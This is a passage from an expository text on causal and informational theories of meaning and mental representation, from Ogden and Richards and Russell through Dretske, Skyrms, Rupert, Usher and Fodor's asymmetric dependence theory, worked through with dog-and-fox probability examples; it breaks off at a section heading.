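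Ogden and Richards said less about general beliefs, such as the belief that all match-scrapes are followed by flames. They suggested that such a belief arises from particular expectations that have come true, and that no expectation already shown to be false can contribute to it. Repeated success mainly affects how strongly a person holds the belief, not what it refers to, and a single experience sometimes seems to be enough to form it. So the person with 20 failures in 200 could come to believe that all scrapes lead to flames only if the failures had no part in forming the belief, perhaps because they came later.

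Ogden and Richards still had to explain the difference between "all" and "some". When all of a child's fingers are sticky, checking each finger gives the same result as thinking of them all, but on another day the smallest fingers do not need washing. Ogden and Richards thought such experiences leave traces that later help shape general thoughts. They called the account very tentative and hoped Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes would improve it.

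### Russell's account from effects

In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell started from what a word does to a person who understands it. In his example, as McElvenny retells it, someone crossing a street hears a warning that a car is coming and jumps aside, just as they would at the sight of the car. On this view the word means the car because, through past experience, it has acquired some of the car's effects on the hearer. Russell had applied the same idea to animals in 1920. If a trainer makes a bear stand on a hot floor while music plays, the music comes to mean the hot floor, and the bear will later dance when it hears the music on a cold floor.

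This explains warnings better than stories, since a person who hears about a car that passed last year does not jump. Russell therefore brought in mental images, which words call up when the things they mean are absent. Ogden and Richards objected that some people may not have images at all, and that a hungry person's mouth waters without any image of a taste. Their best argument is that someone who pictures an afanc, a monster of Welsh legend, is already thinking of an afanc before the image appears, and accepts or rejects the image according to whether it suits the thought, so the image cannot be what makes the thought about an afanc. Russell seems to have accepted the general point, since a later edition of their book reports that in 1926 he admitted that images should not be used to explain meaning. McElvenny considers the dispute minor, because the thought in Ogden and Richards's theory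 and the image in Russell's are both reactions that an organism has learned from past stimuli.

A more important difference is that Ogden and Richards start from what has accompanied a sign, while Russell starts from what the sign brings about. Russell's 1926 review of *The Meaning of Meaning* contains a rough version of this contrast, in which Ogden and Richards have a "causal" theory and "Mr Russell's" is an "effect" theory. The third person suggests that he was quoting someone else's description. On Russell's theory, the music means the hot floor because it makes the bear dance, whatever the floor is like today. On Ogden and Richards's theory, the music is a sign of heat that would accompany it now, so the bear's interpretation is false if the floor is cold.

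Ogden and Richards thought Russell's account was unclear about which effects of a word are the appropriate ones. They also objected that a word's effects vary while its meaning stays the same. A shout of "Dog!" may make a postman stop and a child run forward. But Russell has a good reply, which is that a dog would have the same two effects on the same two people. Words that differ in meaning but have the same effect are harder for him. "Car!" and "Lorry!" make a pedestrian jump in the same way, so he needs finer effects to tell their meanings apart.

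In practice, Ogden and Richards also relied on a thought's effects to find out what it refers to. In an experiment they suggested, the experimenter asks someone to think of magenta and then shows them various colors. Often the person was thinking of another color. The experimenter learns this from how the person responds to the samples, not from a record of which colors the person has seen.

Griffin (2020), in *Russell's Use Theory of Meaning*, stresses that Russell's 1921 book gives an account of what it is to understand an utterance, and defends him against the charge that he thought a word has meaning just by standing for a thing. By 1940, Russell had moved closer to a causal theory of meaning. Soles (1981), in *Russell's causal theory of meaning*, examines his later view that when someone points out a dog by saying "dog", they mean whatever object they noticed that caused them to say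 it.

Soles finds incorrect use of a word easy to explain in causal terms. The speaker's utterances of the word have different causes from other people's. It is much harder to explain what happens when someone who knows the word well applies it to the wrong thing. Russell could place the error between the object and the speaker's perception of it, but then the perception, not the object, seems to cause the utterance and so to be what the word means. Ogden and Richards avoid this particular difficulty because, on their theory, the referent of a belief does not have to be its cause.

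Neither reviewer was convinced by Ogden and Richards's book. In 1923, in the first of two reviews, Russell called it "undoubtedly important and valuable" but could not decide whether it had achieved its aim. He thought Ogden and Richards were too ready to believe that every question would be easy once the obscurities of metaphysicians were removed. McElvenny attributes Russell's reservations mainly to a difference in purpose. Russell wanted a logically perfect language for philosophy and science, whereas Ogden and Richards wanted to help ordinary speakers understand one another.

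Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, had discussed the theory with Ogden and Richards in 1920, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*. He reviewed their book unfavourably in 1924. He regarded the causal analysis of reference as its main original idea, but complained that Ogden and Richards did not see that there are logical problems, and that they proposed to replace philosophy with psychology and a "science of symbolism". Ramsey later developed his own theory of belief, which starts from the actions a belief leads to.

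### Which characters, and how uniform

Ogden and Richards knew that what counts as a context depends on how one describes the events. A perfectly uniform context is easy to find if the descriptions are general enough, since every event is followed by some other event, but if they are very specific, the same combination may never recur. Ogden and Richards therefore said that contexts need only be probable, and that one can always raise the probability by adding suitable members.

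Suppose that 170 of the 200 matches were dry, of which 168 lit, and 30 were damp, of which 12 lit. A scrape led to a flame 90% of the time overall, 99% of the time for dry matches and 40% for damp ones. Someone who strikes a damp match without knowing that it is damp still expects a flame. Whether the scrape belongs to a context that makes a flame probable depends on whether dampness is among the characters, and Ogden and Richards gave no rule for deciding this. They also didn't say how probable the flame has to be. A person whose faulty lighter works one time in five can surely still think of a flame on pressing the button.

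In a footnote, they allowed a character to take the form "being either A or B or C". This brings back the disjunction problem. If the 20 matches that did not light fizzled instead, a scrape was followed by a flame 90% of the time, but by "a flame or a fizzle" every time. If a person's expectation is about whatever completes the more uniform context, it cannot be wrong about match number 201, because a fizzle would fulfil it as well as a flame would. Similarly, a dog-like shape at dusk goes more uniformly with "dog or fox" than with "dog".

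Ogden and Richards could answer that the expectation resembles the thoughts caused by flames, not those caused by fizzles. This is a fair reply for matches, since people can easily tell a flame from a fizzle, but it does not help with foxes that are mistaken for dogs. If someone has repeatedly taken foxes for dogs at dusk, foxes have caused exactly the same kind of thoughts as dogs have.

It is also unclear whether a pattern must recur in the world at large or only in one creature's life. The chicken had tasted a single striped caterpillar, so the recurring pattern is presumably one in nature, where such stripes generally go with a bad taste. But the gong went with scraps for the dog in one household, and gongs in general do not. Similarly, a person might see a black cat ten times and, purely by chance, have bad luck soon afterwards nine times. If contexts must hold in the world at large,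 the cat is not a sign of bad luck and the person has not interpreted it. Yet the person clearly expects bad luck, and the expectation can be false. This suggests that the person's own history has to count, even when it does not reflect a pattern in the wider world.

Ogden and Richards admitted that their theory needed a satisfactory account of probability and that none was in sight. They also admitted that contexts depend on one another. For example, putting a penny into a slot machine produces a bar of chocolate only as long as cocoa trees grow, copper keeps its weight and someone inspects the machine. They expected psychological contexts to be at least as hard to isolate.

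### Building logical form from contexts

Ramsey's complaint applies most clearly to thoughts that contain "not", "or" and "all". *The Meaning of Meaning* treats the logical form of a thought as the structure of the contexts that produce it, but leaves most of the details to be worked out later. It describes its account of "not p" as "still conjectural".

Negation causes trouble even in the match example. Someone who notices that the match is damp may correctly expect that there will be no flame. But according to step 4, an expectation is true only if some event completes the context, and here no flame occurs. Ogden and Richards did not want to admit negative facts, such as the fact that there is no flame, as extra items for beliefs to refer to. They could say that the person expects something else, perhaps a dark match head after a dull scrape. But a person can expect that there will be no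 flame without any definite idea of what will happen instead.

The order in which a thought combines its parts is another difficulty. Suppose that a dog and a cat are both asleep, so the belief that the dog is chasing the cat and the belief that the cat is chasing the dog are both false. If the simple references in each belief are to dogs, cats and chasing, the two beliefs have the same scattered referents, although they are different beliefs.

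A defender could divide the beliefs into more specific parts. People have seen dogs chasing things and cats running away from things, and these experiences could support different references. The belief that the dog is chasing the cat would refer to chasing dogs and chased cats, and the belief that the cat is chasing the dog would refer to chasing cats and chased dogs. But the first belief would then have the same parts as the belief that the dog is chasing something and something is chasing the cat, which would be true if the dog were chasing a rabbit while a fox chased the cat. To distinguish these beliefs, the theory has to explain how a thought can represent a single chase with the dog as the chaser and the cat as the chased. Ogden and Richards said only that relations between contexts supply the required structure, and that psychology would one day have to find out what those relations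 are.

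## Measuring the tie between a state and its object

Ogden and Richards left open how uniform a context has to be. Later causal theorists used probabilities in their definitions. They asked how strongly a state and a condition in the world covary, meaning how regularly they occur together.

An imaginary case helps to compare their answers. An animal meets 60 dogs, 40 foxes and 100 cats. One of its internal states, D, fires for 54 of the dogs, 4 of the foxes and none of the cats. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat these proportions as probabilities, so the animal's chance of meeting a dog is 60/200, or 0.3.

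### Dretske's requirement of certainty

Dretske started from communication theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 and which engineers use to design channels such as telephone lines. The theory measures amounts of information in bits, where one bit is the amount that a fair coin toss generates. A throw of a fair die has six equally likely results, so it generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. The amount is the same whichever number comes up. Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, reports a popular view that the theory therefore has nothing to do with content. Dretske agreed that an average amount of information has no content, but he thought that the probabilities used to calculate it could show what information a particular signal carries.

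Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition from his 1981 book. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, the reading on a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if, given that reading, the probability of there being fuel is 1.

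In the example, dogs account for 54 of the 58 firings of D. The probability of a dog given D is therefore 0.93, so D does not carry the information that a dog is present. It does carry the information that a dog or a fox is present, because D raises the probability of that from 0.5 to 1. If the animal already knew that there were no foxes nearby, that knowledge would be part of k, and the same firing would carry the information that a dog is present.

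Dretske had three reasons for insisting on a probability of exactly 1. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A signal could then carry the information that an animal is brown (probability 0.91) and the information that it is large (also 0.91), but not that it is both, because the probability of both might be only 0.82. Information could also be lost along a chain. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, C might make A only 83% likely. This would violate what Dretske called the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Finally, he thought any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. If 94 balls in a bag are red and 6 are white, someone who draws one without looking does not know that the ball is red.

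The probabilities also have to come from a lawful connection, like the one between a compass and the North Pole. If black cats precede bad luck only by coincidence, they carry no information about it. Ogden and Richards, by contrast, had no clear way to exclude such coincidences.

Critics doubted that anything in nature meets Dretske's standard. *Probability and information* considers a Geiger counter whose click makes it certain that a source has emitted an alpha ray. Real counters always produce some false alarms and misses, so their clicks would not carry this information, a result the paper regards as absurd. Dretske's general reply to such worries was that we measure information against background conditions we treat as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could break, for example, but while it works we give that possibility a probability of 0. This reply is convincing for broken springs but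 less convincing for a counter's false alarms, which happen during normal operation.

### Skyrms's logarithm of a ratio

In 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a measure that does not require certainty. The information that a signal carries about a condition is

log₂ [P(condition | signal) / P(condition)]

This logarithm is positive if the signal makes the condition more likely, negative if it makes it less likely and zero if it makes no difference. D raises the probability of a dog from 0.3 to 0.93, which is about 1.6 bits. It raises the probability of "dog or fox" from 0.5 to 1, which is 1 bit. It lowers the probability of a fox from 0.2 to 0.07, which is about −1.5 bits, and the probability of a cat to 0, which makes the logarithm minus infinity.

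Skyrms took the content of a signal to be the whole list of these values, one for each possible condition. The list includes the content that Dretske's rule would give, since it shows that D rules out every animal except dogs and foxes, and it also shows that D favors dogs. But the list can't be mistaken the way a thought can. When a fox sets off D, it is still true that D makes a dog 93% likely. A theorist who wants to call this firing an error has to pick one item on the list as what D represents, and the obvious choice is the one with the highest value.

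### How a signalling game creates a tie

Skyrms also wanted to explain how signals come to carry information. He used signalling games, which David Lewis had introduced in 1969. In a simple version, a dog is nearby half the time, and only the sender can see whether it is there. The sender shows a red or a blue flag to a receiver, who has to hide or stay. Both players do well if the receiver hides when there is a dog and stays when there isn't.

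At first they choose at random. The sender has two urns, one for when there is a dog and one for when there is not. Each holds one red ball and one blue ball, and the sender draws a ball to decide which flag to show. The receiver has an urn for each flag, each with one ball marked "hide" and one marked "stay". The players put back the balls they draw, and after a success each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they used.

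Before the first round, a red flag leaves the probability of a dog at 0.5, so it carries 0 bits about dogs. Suppose there is a dog, the sender happens to show red and the receiver happens to hide. The sender's urn for dogs now has two red balls and one blue. The chance of a red flag is now 2/3 if there is a dog and still 1/2 if there is not, so a red flag makes a dog 4/7 likely and carries about 0.2 bits. The first success makes another success with red slightly more likely, which would strengthen the tie further. If the sender eventually shows red only for dogs, a red flag carries 1 bit, though the players could equally have settled on blue.

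Neither player needs to know what the flags mean, and the rule for adding balls does not mention meaning. The tie between a flag and a condition comes from chance and from the reward for acting suitably. When there are more than two conditions, players can also settle on one flag for both dogs and foxes. It would then be reasonable to say that the flag means "dog or fox", and this would not be a defect in the theory.

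### Rupert's success rates

Dretske's rule depends on how likely it is that a dog is present once D has fired. Rupert's Best Test Theory instead uses how likely D is to fire in response to a dog. It says that a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it, where natural kinds are roughly the kinds that successful sciences recognize. Rupert measured this efficiency by a success rate, which for D and dogs is the number of times a dog has caused D divided by the number of times a dog has caused any mental term. If every animal in the example causes some term, the rate is 54/60, or 0.9, for dogs and 4/40, or 0.1, for foxes, so D refers to dogs. Animals that cause no term are not counted, so if the six dogs that did not cause D caused no other term either, the rate for dogs would be 54/54, or 1.

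The two questions can have very different answers. Rupert thinks that horses cause only a small share of his "horse" thoughts, but that when a horse makes him think of something, he thinks "horse" about 99% of the time. Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that the kind of reliability an animal needs depends on how harmful its mistakes are. A hungry predator that loses little by a wasted attack should respond to nearly all its prey, even if it also responds to many other things. If attacking the wrong animal would be fatal, the predator should respond only when it is almost certain. Rupert answers that people rarely act on a thought automatically, so the harms and benefits of one fixed response are a poor guide to what human thoughts refer to.

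Rupert's success rates are closely related to Skyrms's measure. The probability of D across all 200 encounters is 58/200, or 0.29. Dividing the firing rate for dogs by this gives 0.9/0.29, or 3.1, which by Bayes' theorem is the same ratio as 0.93/0.3. Because the divisor is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the highest firing rate also has the highest log ratio.

This explains why "dog or fox" scores lower than "dog". Its firing rate is 58/100, or 0.58, which is an average of the rates for dogs and foxes and so cannot be higher than the rate for dogs. D can also refer to dogs even when most of its firings are errors. Suppose the animal meets 4,000 foxes instead of 40 and D still fires for a tenth of them. Foxes then cause 400 of the 454 firings, but the rate for dogs is still 0.9, so D still refers to dogs.

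Taking the highest value has the opposite fault of favoring conditions that are too narrow. Suppose that the animal saw 30 of the dogs in good light, and that D fired for all 30. "Dog in good light" then has a firing rate of 1 and a log ratio of 1.8 bits, so it scores higher than "dog". Rupert considers a similar objection about typical-looking tigers. He replies that they are not a natural kind, and that kinds with nearly equal rates would share the reference anyway. He defends the restriction to natural kinds by arguing that a theorist should relate mental terms to kinds that science already recognizes, not to kinds invented as counterexamples. This seems fair for terms that do refer to natural kinds, but "chair" and "birthday" need another theory. Rupert's principle also covers only simple terms whose reference does not depend on the thinker's intentions. His likeliest example is an infant's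 term for physical objects.

### Usher's second comparison

In 2001, Marius Usher, a psychologist, proposed a theory based on mutual information, the measure in communication theory of how much one thing reveals about another. As Artiga and Sebastián set it out, a state R represents a condition S if and only if:

1. S makes R more likely than any other condition does;
2. R makes S more likely than any other internal state does.

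The second comparison is easiest to understand if the animal has another state, M, that fires for all 60 dogs, 38 of the 40 foxes and 90 of the 100 cats. Dogs trigger M more reliably than foxes or cats, so the first comparison alone suggests that M represents dogs. But the probability of a dog is only 32% (60/188) given M, compared with 93% given D. On Usher's theory, D therefore represents dogs and M does not. Rupert could say that M refers to all three kinds because its rates for them (1, 0.95 and 0.9) are close enough.

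Artiga and Sebastián object that the second comparison allows only one state to represent any given thing. If a state in the visual system and another in the auditory system both track the path of a moving ball, the path will almost certainly be slightly more likely given one state than given the other. The other state would then not represent the path at all, even if it was a useful backup. Usher could let states that nearly tie share a content, but two states can represent the same thing even if one is much less reliable.

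### Look-alikes, electrodes and questions

All the measures except Dretske's give the right answer about foxes, because foxes rarely set off D. Drone flies are a harder case, because these harmless insects evolved to look like honeybees and some predators avoid both. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that bees and drone flies each set off a predator's state 60% of the time, so neither passes Usher's first comparison. If bees evolved to look slightly less like typical bees, the flies would have the higher rate, and by that comparison the state would represent drone flies. But representing drone flies would not explain why the predator avoids a harmless meal.

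Dretske could handle brain interference, such as electrodes or LSD, by treating an undisturbed brain as one of the conditions he holds fixed. Rupert counts only what has actually happened to a thinker, so electrodes make no difference to people who have never had one. LSD is harder for him because a chemical is a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the drug would trigger different terms on different occasions, so its success rate for each would be low. This reply works only if each dose triggers a few terms at most. Rupert counts an occasion as a success for a term even if other terms occur too, so a dose that triggered every term at once would be a success for all of them.

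A question about an animal may trigger a person's mental term for it more reliably than the animal does. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a child who often hears "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but has seldom seen a pig and does not always recognize one. Since a sentence is presumably a linguistic natural kind, Rupert's theory would imply that the child's "pig" term refers to the question. On Dretske's theory, any thought of a dog that a question might have caused does not carry the information that there is a dog.

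### Nearer links

The measures do worst with the causes that lie between an object and a state. Suppose D fires only when a certain kind of pattern appears on the animal's retina. Of the 60 dogs, 56 produce such a pattern. Four foxes also produce one, but no cats do. D fires for 58 of the resulting 60 patterns.

| Condition | Probability before D fires | Probability given D | Log ratio | Firing rate |
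|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.93 | 1.6 bits | 0.90 |
| Dog or fox | 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 bit | 0.58 |
| Retinal pattern | 0.30 | 1 | 1.7 bits | 0.97 |

The pattern does better than the dog on every measure. By Dretske's rule, D carries the information that the pattern is present, but not that a dog is present. The pattern also has the higher log ratio and the higher firing rate, so it does better on Usher's first comparison too.

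Better eyesight would not solve the problem, because if every dog produced the pattern, nothing else did, and D never failed, the dog and the pattern would tie on all the measures. Dretske accepted that a signal carries many pieces of information at once. The sound of a doorbell, for example, carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button. This is reasonable for information, but a theory of content has to specify which piece the state represents.

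Artiga and Sebastián doubt that Rupert's restriction to natural kinds solves the problem. If photons and patterns of neural activity are natural kinds, they remain candidates, along with the dog, for what the state is about. If they are not, Rupert's theory cannot explain how anyone thinks about them, as vision scientists do every day. Rupert defines natural kinds broadly, so he probably has to accept that some causes nearer than the dog are also candidates.

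Chris Eliasmith also holds that a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical tie to. To exclude nearer causes inside the brain, he proposes that a state cannot represent anything the brain computes it from. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this fails to exclude the light outside the eye, and that it wrongly denies that some states represent other states of the brain or body.

In *Disjunction and distality*, Roche and Sober (2019) examined 8 basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both.

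## How a state can be caused by the wrong thing and be mistaken

Success rates and log ratios favored dogs as the content of D in the example because foxes seldom set D off. But people can make the same mistake often, and even a rare mistake needs an explanation. When Fodor set out the disjunction problem in 1984, his argument did not depend on how often foxes cause the state. He argued that if a state's content comes from its causes, it is hard to see how the state could ever be false. Suppose that D represents whatever condition causes it:

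1. If a condition causes D, that condition obtains.
2. D is true if the condition it represents obtains.
3. D is therefore true whenever it occurs.

One reply is that D's content depends on what causes states of its type, not on what caused it this time. If it is a law that dogs cause D, then D means "dog" on every occasion and is false when a fox causes it. Fodor called such exceptional occurrences wild. But foxes at dusk cause D just as lawfully as dogs do, so by Dretske's standard D carries only the information that a dog or a fox is present. If that is D's content, D is true when a fox causes it, and the occurrence is not wild.

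Knowing more about D's causes does not help explain how D can be mistaken. Suppose a theorist discovers that a fox causes D only if it is at least 40 meters away and in dim light. D then means "dog, or distant fox in dim light", so the person who sees such a fox is still right. If stuffed dogs also cause D, its meaning includes them too.

The causes of D must also include things that would cause it, even if they never have. Fodor reports that Dretske accepted this. Dretske considered a planet with two liquids, water and a look-alike with a different chemical makeup, and a person there who learned the word "water" from samples of only one of them. He held that this person's beliefs about "water" are about either liquid, since the other one would have prompted the word too. On this view, D is about everything that does or would cause it, so it is never false. To allow for error, the theory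 needs some fact that distinguishes dogs from foxes as causes of D.

Banning contents that contain "or" would not work, because some states do cover two kinds. For example, Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that the word "jade" applies to two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

Philosophers still have no agreed solution. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* cites three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, who said that people there take it for granted that nobody ever properly solved the problem. The post's writer disagreed with this pessimism and thought that Dretske, Fodor and others had made important progress.

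### Causes under normal conditions

In 1977, Stampe proposed that only the causes that operate under normal conditions determine what a state represents. One of his examples was a tree stump. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean that the tree lived for twelve years. In a severe drought it may add no ring, so a twelve-year-old tree may have only eleven. Stampe could say that these rings misrepresent the tree's age, because eleven rings mean eleven years when the weather is normal.

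Similarly, D would mean whatever causes it when the light is good, the animal is close and in full view, and the person's brain is free of drugs and electrodes. Foxes do not cause D under those conditions, so a person who sees one at dusk and thinks of a dog is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who confuses foxes with dogs even under those conditions may not have a state that means "dog", only one that covers the whole dog family.

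Fodor asked what makes conditions normal. A voltmeter with corroded terminals may read zero even though there is a voltage. We say that the reading is wrong, rather than that zero means "no voltage or corroded terminals", because we know that the device is for measuring voltage. A coin in someone's pocket is not for measuring anything, but its diameter varies slightly with the temperatures of the air and the person's body. We could treat a steady body temperature as the normal condition and say that the diameter represents air temperature, or do the reverse, and nothing about the coin favors either choice.

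Fodor concluded that we can separate causes from normal conditions only for things that have a purpose. A voltmeter has one because people intend it for a certain use, but a naturalistic theory of content cannot rely on intentions. Fodor therefore looked for purposes that occur in nature, which is the idea behind theories based on functions.

Even with a satisfactory definition of "normal", the theory would still need a reason to think that a state means the same thing in abnormal conditions as in normal ones. If D means "dog" in good light, it might still mean "dog or fox" in poor light. Fodor made this point with marks that look like tree rings but were made by wood-boring insects. Such a mark would have stood for a year if conditions had been normal, but it doesn't follow that it stands for a year in the actual conditions.

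Requiring normal conditions also fails to exclude some of the other unwanted causes, such as the pattern on the retina, hearing the question about Fido, or having another thought. As Boghossian says, someone musing about horses may go on to muse about cows without anything having gone wrong.

False background beliefs can also produce mistakes in good conditions. In another of Boghossian's examples, a person sees a currawong, an Australian bird, but believes that there are no currawongs in Australia and concludes that it is a magpie. This could happen in bright sunlight to someone with excellent eyes. To count the case as abnormal, a theorist would have to require that the person has no false beliefs about currawongs, but Fodor's rule forbids the expression "false belief". In 1984, Fodor was prepared to accept that beliefs formed in normal circumstances must be true, if a workable theory required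 it. The currawong example suggests that this is hard to accept, because "normal" would then have to mean much more than good light and a healthy brain.

### Causes during a learning period

In 1981, Dretske proposed that a state gets its content from what it responds to while the person is learning. A teacher shows a child dogs in good light and at close range, and the child develops a state that responds selectively to dogs. Later, weaker signals can also trigger the state. If a fox at dusk triggers it, the state keeps the content it acquired during learning, so the child is mistaken. Unlike the appeal to normal conditions, this explains why the state still means "dog" at dusk.

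Fodor objected that nobody can say when the learning period ends. Children spend a long time using a word correctly on some occasions and incorrectly on others, and adults keep learning. The end date matters because only what triggers D after it can count as an error. If the period ends on June 30, a fox that triggers D that day helps determine what D means, but the same fox on July 1 produces a false belief.

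He also pointed out that the proposal covers only learned states, which would mean innate ones could never be false. If a toad is born with the cells that fire when a worm goes by, their firing could never count as a mistake, whatever triggered it.

Fodor thought a further objection was decisive. Suppose that during the child's training every dog triggered D and nothing else did, but only because no fox happened to come by. The day after training ends, a fox triggers D. Nothing important changed in the child overnight, so a fox would also have triggered D on the last day of training. Since Dretske counts what would have happened as well as what did, the training tied D to "dog or fox", and the child who sees the fox is therefore right.

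Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the child if a fox had triggered D on the last day, but not if a dog had. This reply separates dogs from foxes, but Fodor doubted that Dretske would want to give it, because D's content would then depend on what the teacher intended to teach and not on the connection between D and the world. The reply would also break Fodor's own rule, since an intention to teach a child about dogs is already about dogs.

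Correction does not always require a teacher, though. The bad taste of a striped caterpillar corrected Lloyd Morgan's chicken without anyone intending it. A theorist who relied on this kind of correction would explain content by what a response does for the animal, and so by its function.

Jesse Prinz later combined ideas from Dretske and Fodor. According to Artiga (2012), Prinz requires that a concept covary lawfully with the thing it represents, and that this thing be the concept's "incipient cause", roughly what actually led the thinker to form the concept. A fox that might have come by on the last day then makes no difference, because it had no part in forming D. But a dog that did have a part was also an instance of "dog or fox", which D covaries with too, so Prinz still needs a reason to describe the cause as a dog.

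### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed his own solution in 1987 and revised it in 1990. He had come to think it was a mistake to look for special circumstances in which only dogs cause D. In ordinary life, all sorts of things cause thoughts of dogs, and the thoughts are still about dogs. Fodor called this the robustness of meaning. He suggested comparing the causal links with one another, since some may exist only because others do.

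In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, D means "dog" if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause D;
2. for anything else that actually causes D, its causing D depends on dogs' causing D, but dogs' causing D does not depend on its causing D;
3. this dependence holds at one time, and is not a matter of which link came first.

Fodor used "law" to mean the kind of generalization that geologists make, which holds only if other things are equal. He also meant his conditions to be sufficient but not necessary, so a state that doesn't meet them might get its content in another way.

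We can test for the dependence by imagining that one link is broken and asking which others survive. A fox at dusk causes D because the person takes it for a dog, so if dogs did not cause D, foxes would not either. But if the person learned to recognize foxes by their tails, foxes would stop causing D and dogs would still cause it. Similarly, the question about Fido makes the person think of a dog. If dogs caused some other state instead of D, the question would presumably bring up that state. A person who has never heard of a dog called Fido may have no answer to the question, but dogs will still cause D in that person.

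| Link that breaks | Do dogs still cause D? | Do foxes? | Does the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From dogs to D | No | No | No |
| From foxes to D | Yes | No | Yes |
| From the question to D | Yes | Yes | No |

The link from dogs is the only one whose loss would break the others, so D means "dog". The fox and the question both caused a state that means "dog", but the person is mistaken only about the fox.

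The theory allows some contents with an "or" in them. Suppose a poultry farmer has a single state for animals that threaten hens, and both dogs and foxes trigger it. If the farmer became convinced that one of these animals was harmless, the other would still trigger the state. Since neither link depends on the other, the state means neither "dog" nor "fox" alone.

The dependence has to hold at one time to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. Food makes a dog salivate, and after training a bell does too. The bell has this effect only because food had it first, but the dog's salivation does not mean "food" in the way that a thought does. If food suddenly stopped making a trained dog salivate, the bell could still do so, at least for a while, so the third condition excludes the case.

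Fodor's focus on how a state's causes depend on one another now also helps with a case in which someone comes to apply D to dogs after seeing only foxes. Dogs would then cause D only because foxes had once caused it, but we would not want D to mean "fox" for that reason. *Naturalizing Semantics* points out that Fodor's approach is the reverse of Dretske's, which looked to how a state acquired its function. The paper argues that neither account adequately explains error.

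### Electrodes that need no dogs

An electrode can cause D by acting directly on the neurons. If an injury cut these neurons off from the senses, dogs would no longer cause D, but the electrode still would. The electrode's effect therefore does not depend on dogs, and the second condition fails. Adams and Aizawa think this problem is very widespread, because someone could plausibly trigger almost any brain event artificially. In *Fodorian semantics, pathologies, and "Block's problem"* (1993), they name it the Pathologies Problem and argue that it threatens Fodor's theory.

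The word "actually" in Fodor's second condition gives him a partial answer. If no electrode has ever caused D in a person, it doesn't matter that one could. As with Rupert's theory, this avoids the problem for most people. But a single pulse from a surgeon's electrode that caused D would make the condition fail. The patient's D would then no longer qualify as meaning "dog", even though the patient could still think about dogs.

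Fodor can also point out that his conditions are only sufficient. The patient's thoughts would then get their content in some other way, so the patient would not be a counterexample. This defense is logically sound, but it makes the theory less interesting if real brains seldom meet the conditions. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor cannot discuss only imaginary thinkers who satisfy his conditions, and that the dependence has to hold in actual cases.

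### Sensory patterns on which the dog link depends

Fodor's theory also faces the distality problem. Suppose for simplicity that every dog affects D by way of the same retinal pattern. If the pattern stopped causing D, dogs would stop causing D too. But if dogs changed their appearance, they would stop causing D, and the pattern would still cause D whenever it occurred. The link between dogs and D therefore depends on the link between the pattern and D, and not the other way round, so the theory implies that D means the pattern.

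Fodor replied that there is no such single pattern. People recognize animals by sight, sound and smell, and with the right background beliefs, almost any glimpse or whiff could make someone think of a cow. The list of patterns that lead to a thought about cows is therefore endless, and Fodor held that a simple concept cannot have an endless list as its content. Dretske had used a similar argument about a rat that keeps learning new ways to detect snakes.

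This is a good reason to think that D does not mean "pattern one or pattern two or pattern three" and so on, but it does not show that D means "dog". If dogs changed their appearance, sound and smell, they would stop causing D, but each of the old patterns would still cause it. So the links from the patterns don't depend on the link from dogs, although the second condition requires that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there may be no link on which all the others depend, in which case D would have no content by Fodor's conditions. Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, also reject Fodor's reasons for thinking that his theory avoids sensory contents.

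Boghossian accepts Fodor's reply for the sake of argument and reads the theory as applying only to distant causes. D then means the distant cause on which all the other distant causes depend. That gives the right answer for dogs, but the restriction assumes what a solution to the distality problem was supposed to explain.

### Kinds that nobody can tell apart

Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, people called both minerals jade. Suppose that both triggered the same state in someone at that time. Because the person could not tell the minerals apart, anything that stopped one from triggering the state would also have stopped the other. Each mineral's link to the state depended on the other's, so the state meant neither "jadeite" nor "nephrite".

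The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Fodor's conditions also prevent the state from meaning "jade". If jade stopped triggering the state, jadeite and nephrite would stop too. But if either mineral stopped triggering it, so would the other, and then jade would no longer trigger it. The dependence is again mutual, so the state ends up with no content.

Boghossian developed the difficulty with an imaginary liquid, ABC. It differs chemically from water, but the difference shows only in gravity too strong for a human to survive. Suppose there is plenty of ABC on Pluto. Someone who went there would call it "water", and in any situation a person could be in, whatever made them respond to water would also make them respond to ABC. By Fodor's test, their "water" thoughts would then be about both liquids. Yet we ordinarily take "water" to refer only to the kind of stuff in our rivers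 and lakes.

Fodor replied by adding the condition that a state can mean a certain kind of thing only if things of that kind have actually caused it at some time. ABC on Pluto has never caused anyone to think of water, so thoughts of water do not mean ABC. This reply works for look-alikes that are far away.

But Boghossian then supposed that our own rivers contain traces of ABC. The ABC would sometimes cause thoughts of water, so Fodor's new condition would no longer exclude it from what those thoughts are about. Boghossian regards it as an impurity, like the iron pyrites that early prospectors might have found among their gold. People could be wrong to call it water even if they could never discover the error. Fodor admitted that his theory still requires people to be able to distinguish a thing from whatever else has actually caused the same state. He considered this requirement modest,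 but Boghossian sees no reason to accept it.

### Why foxes would depend on dogs

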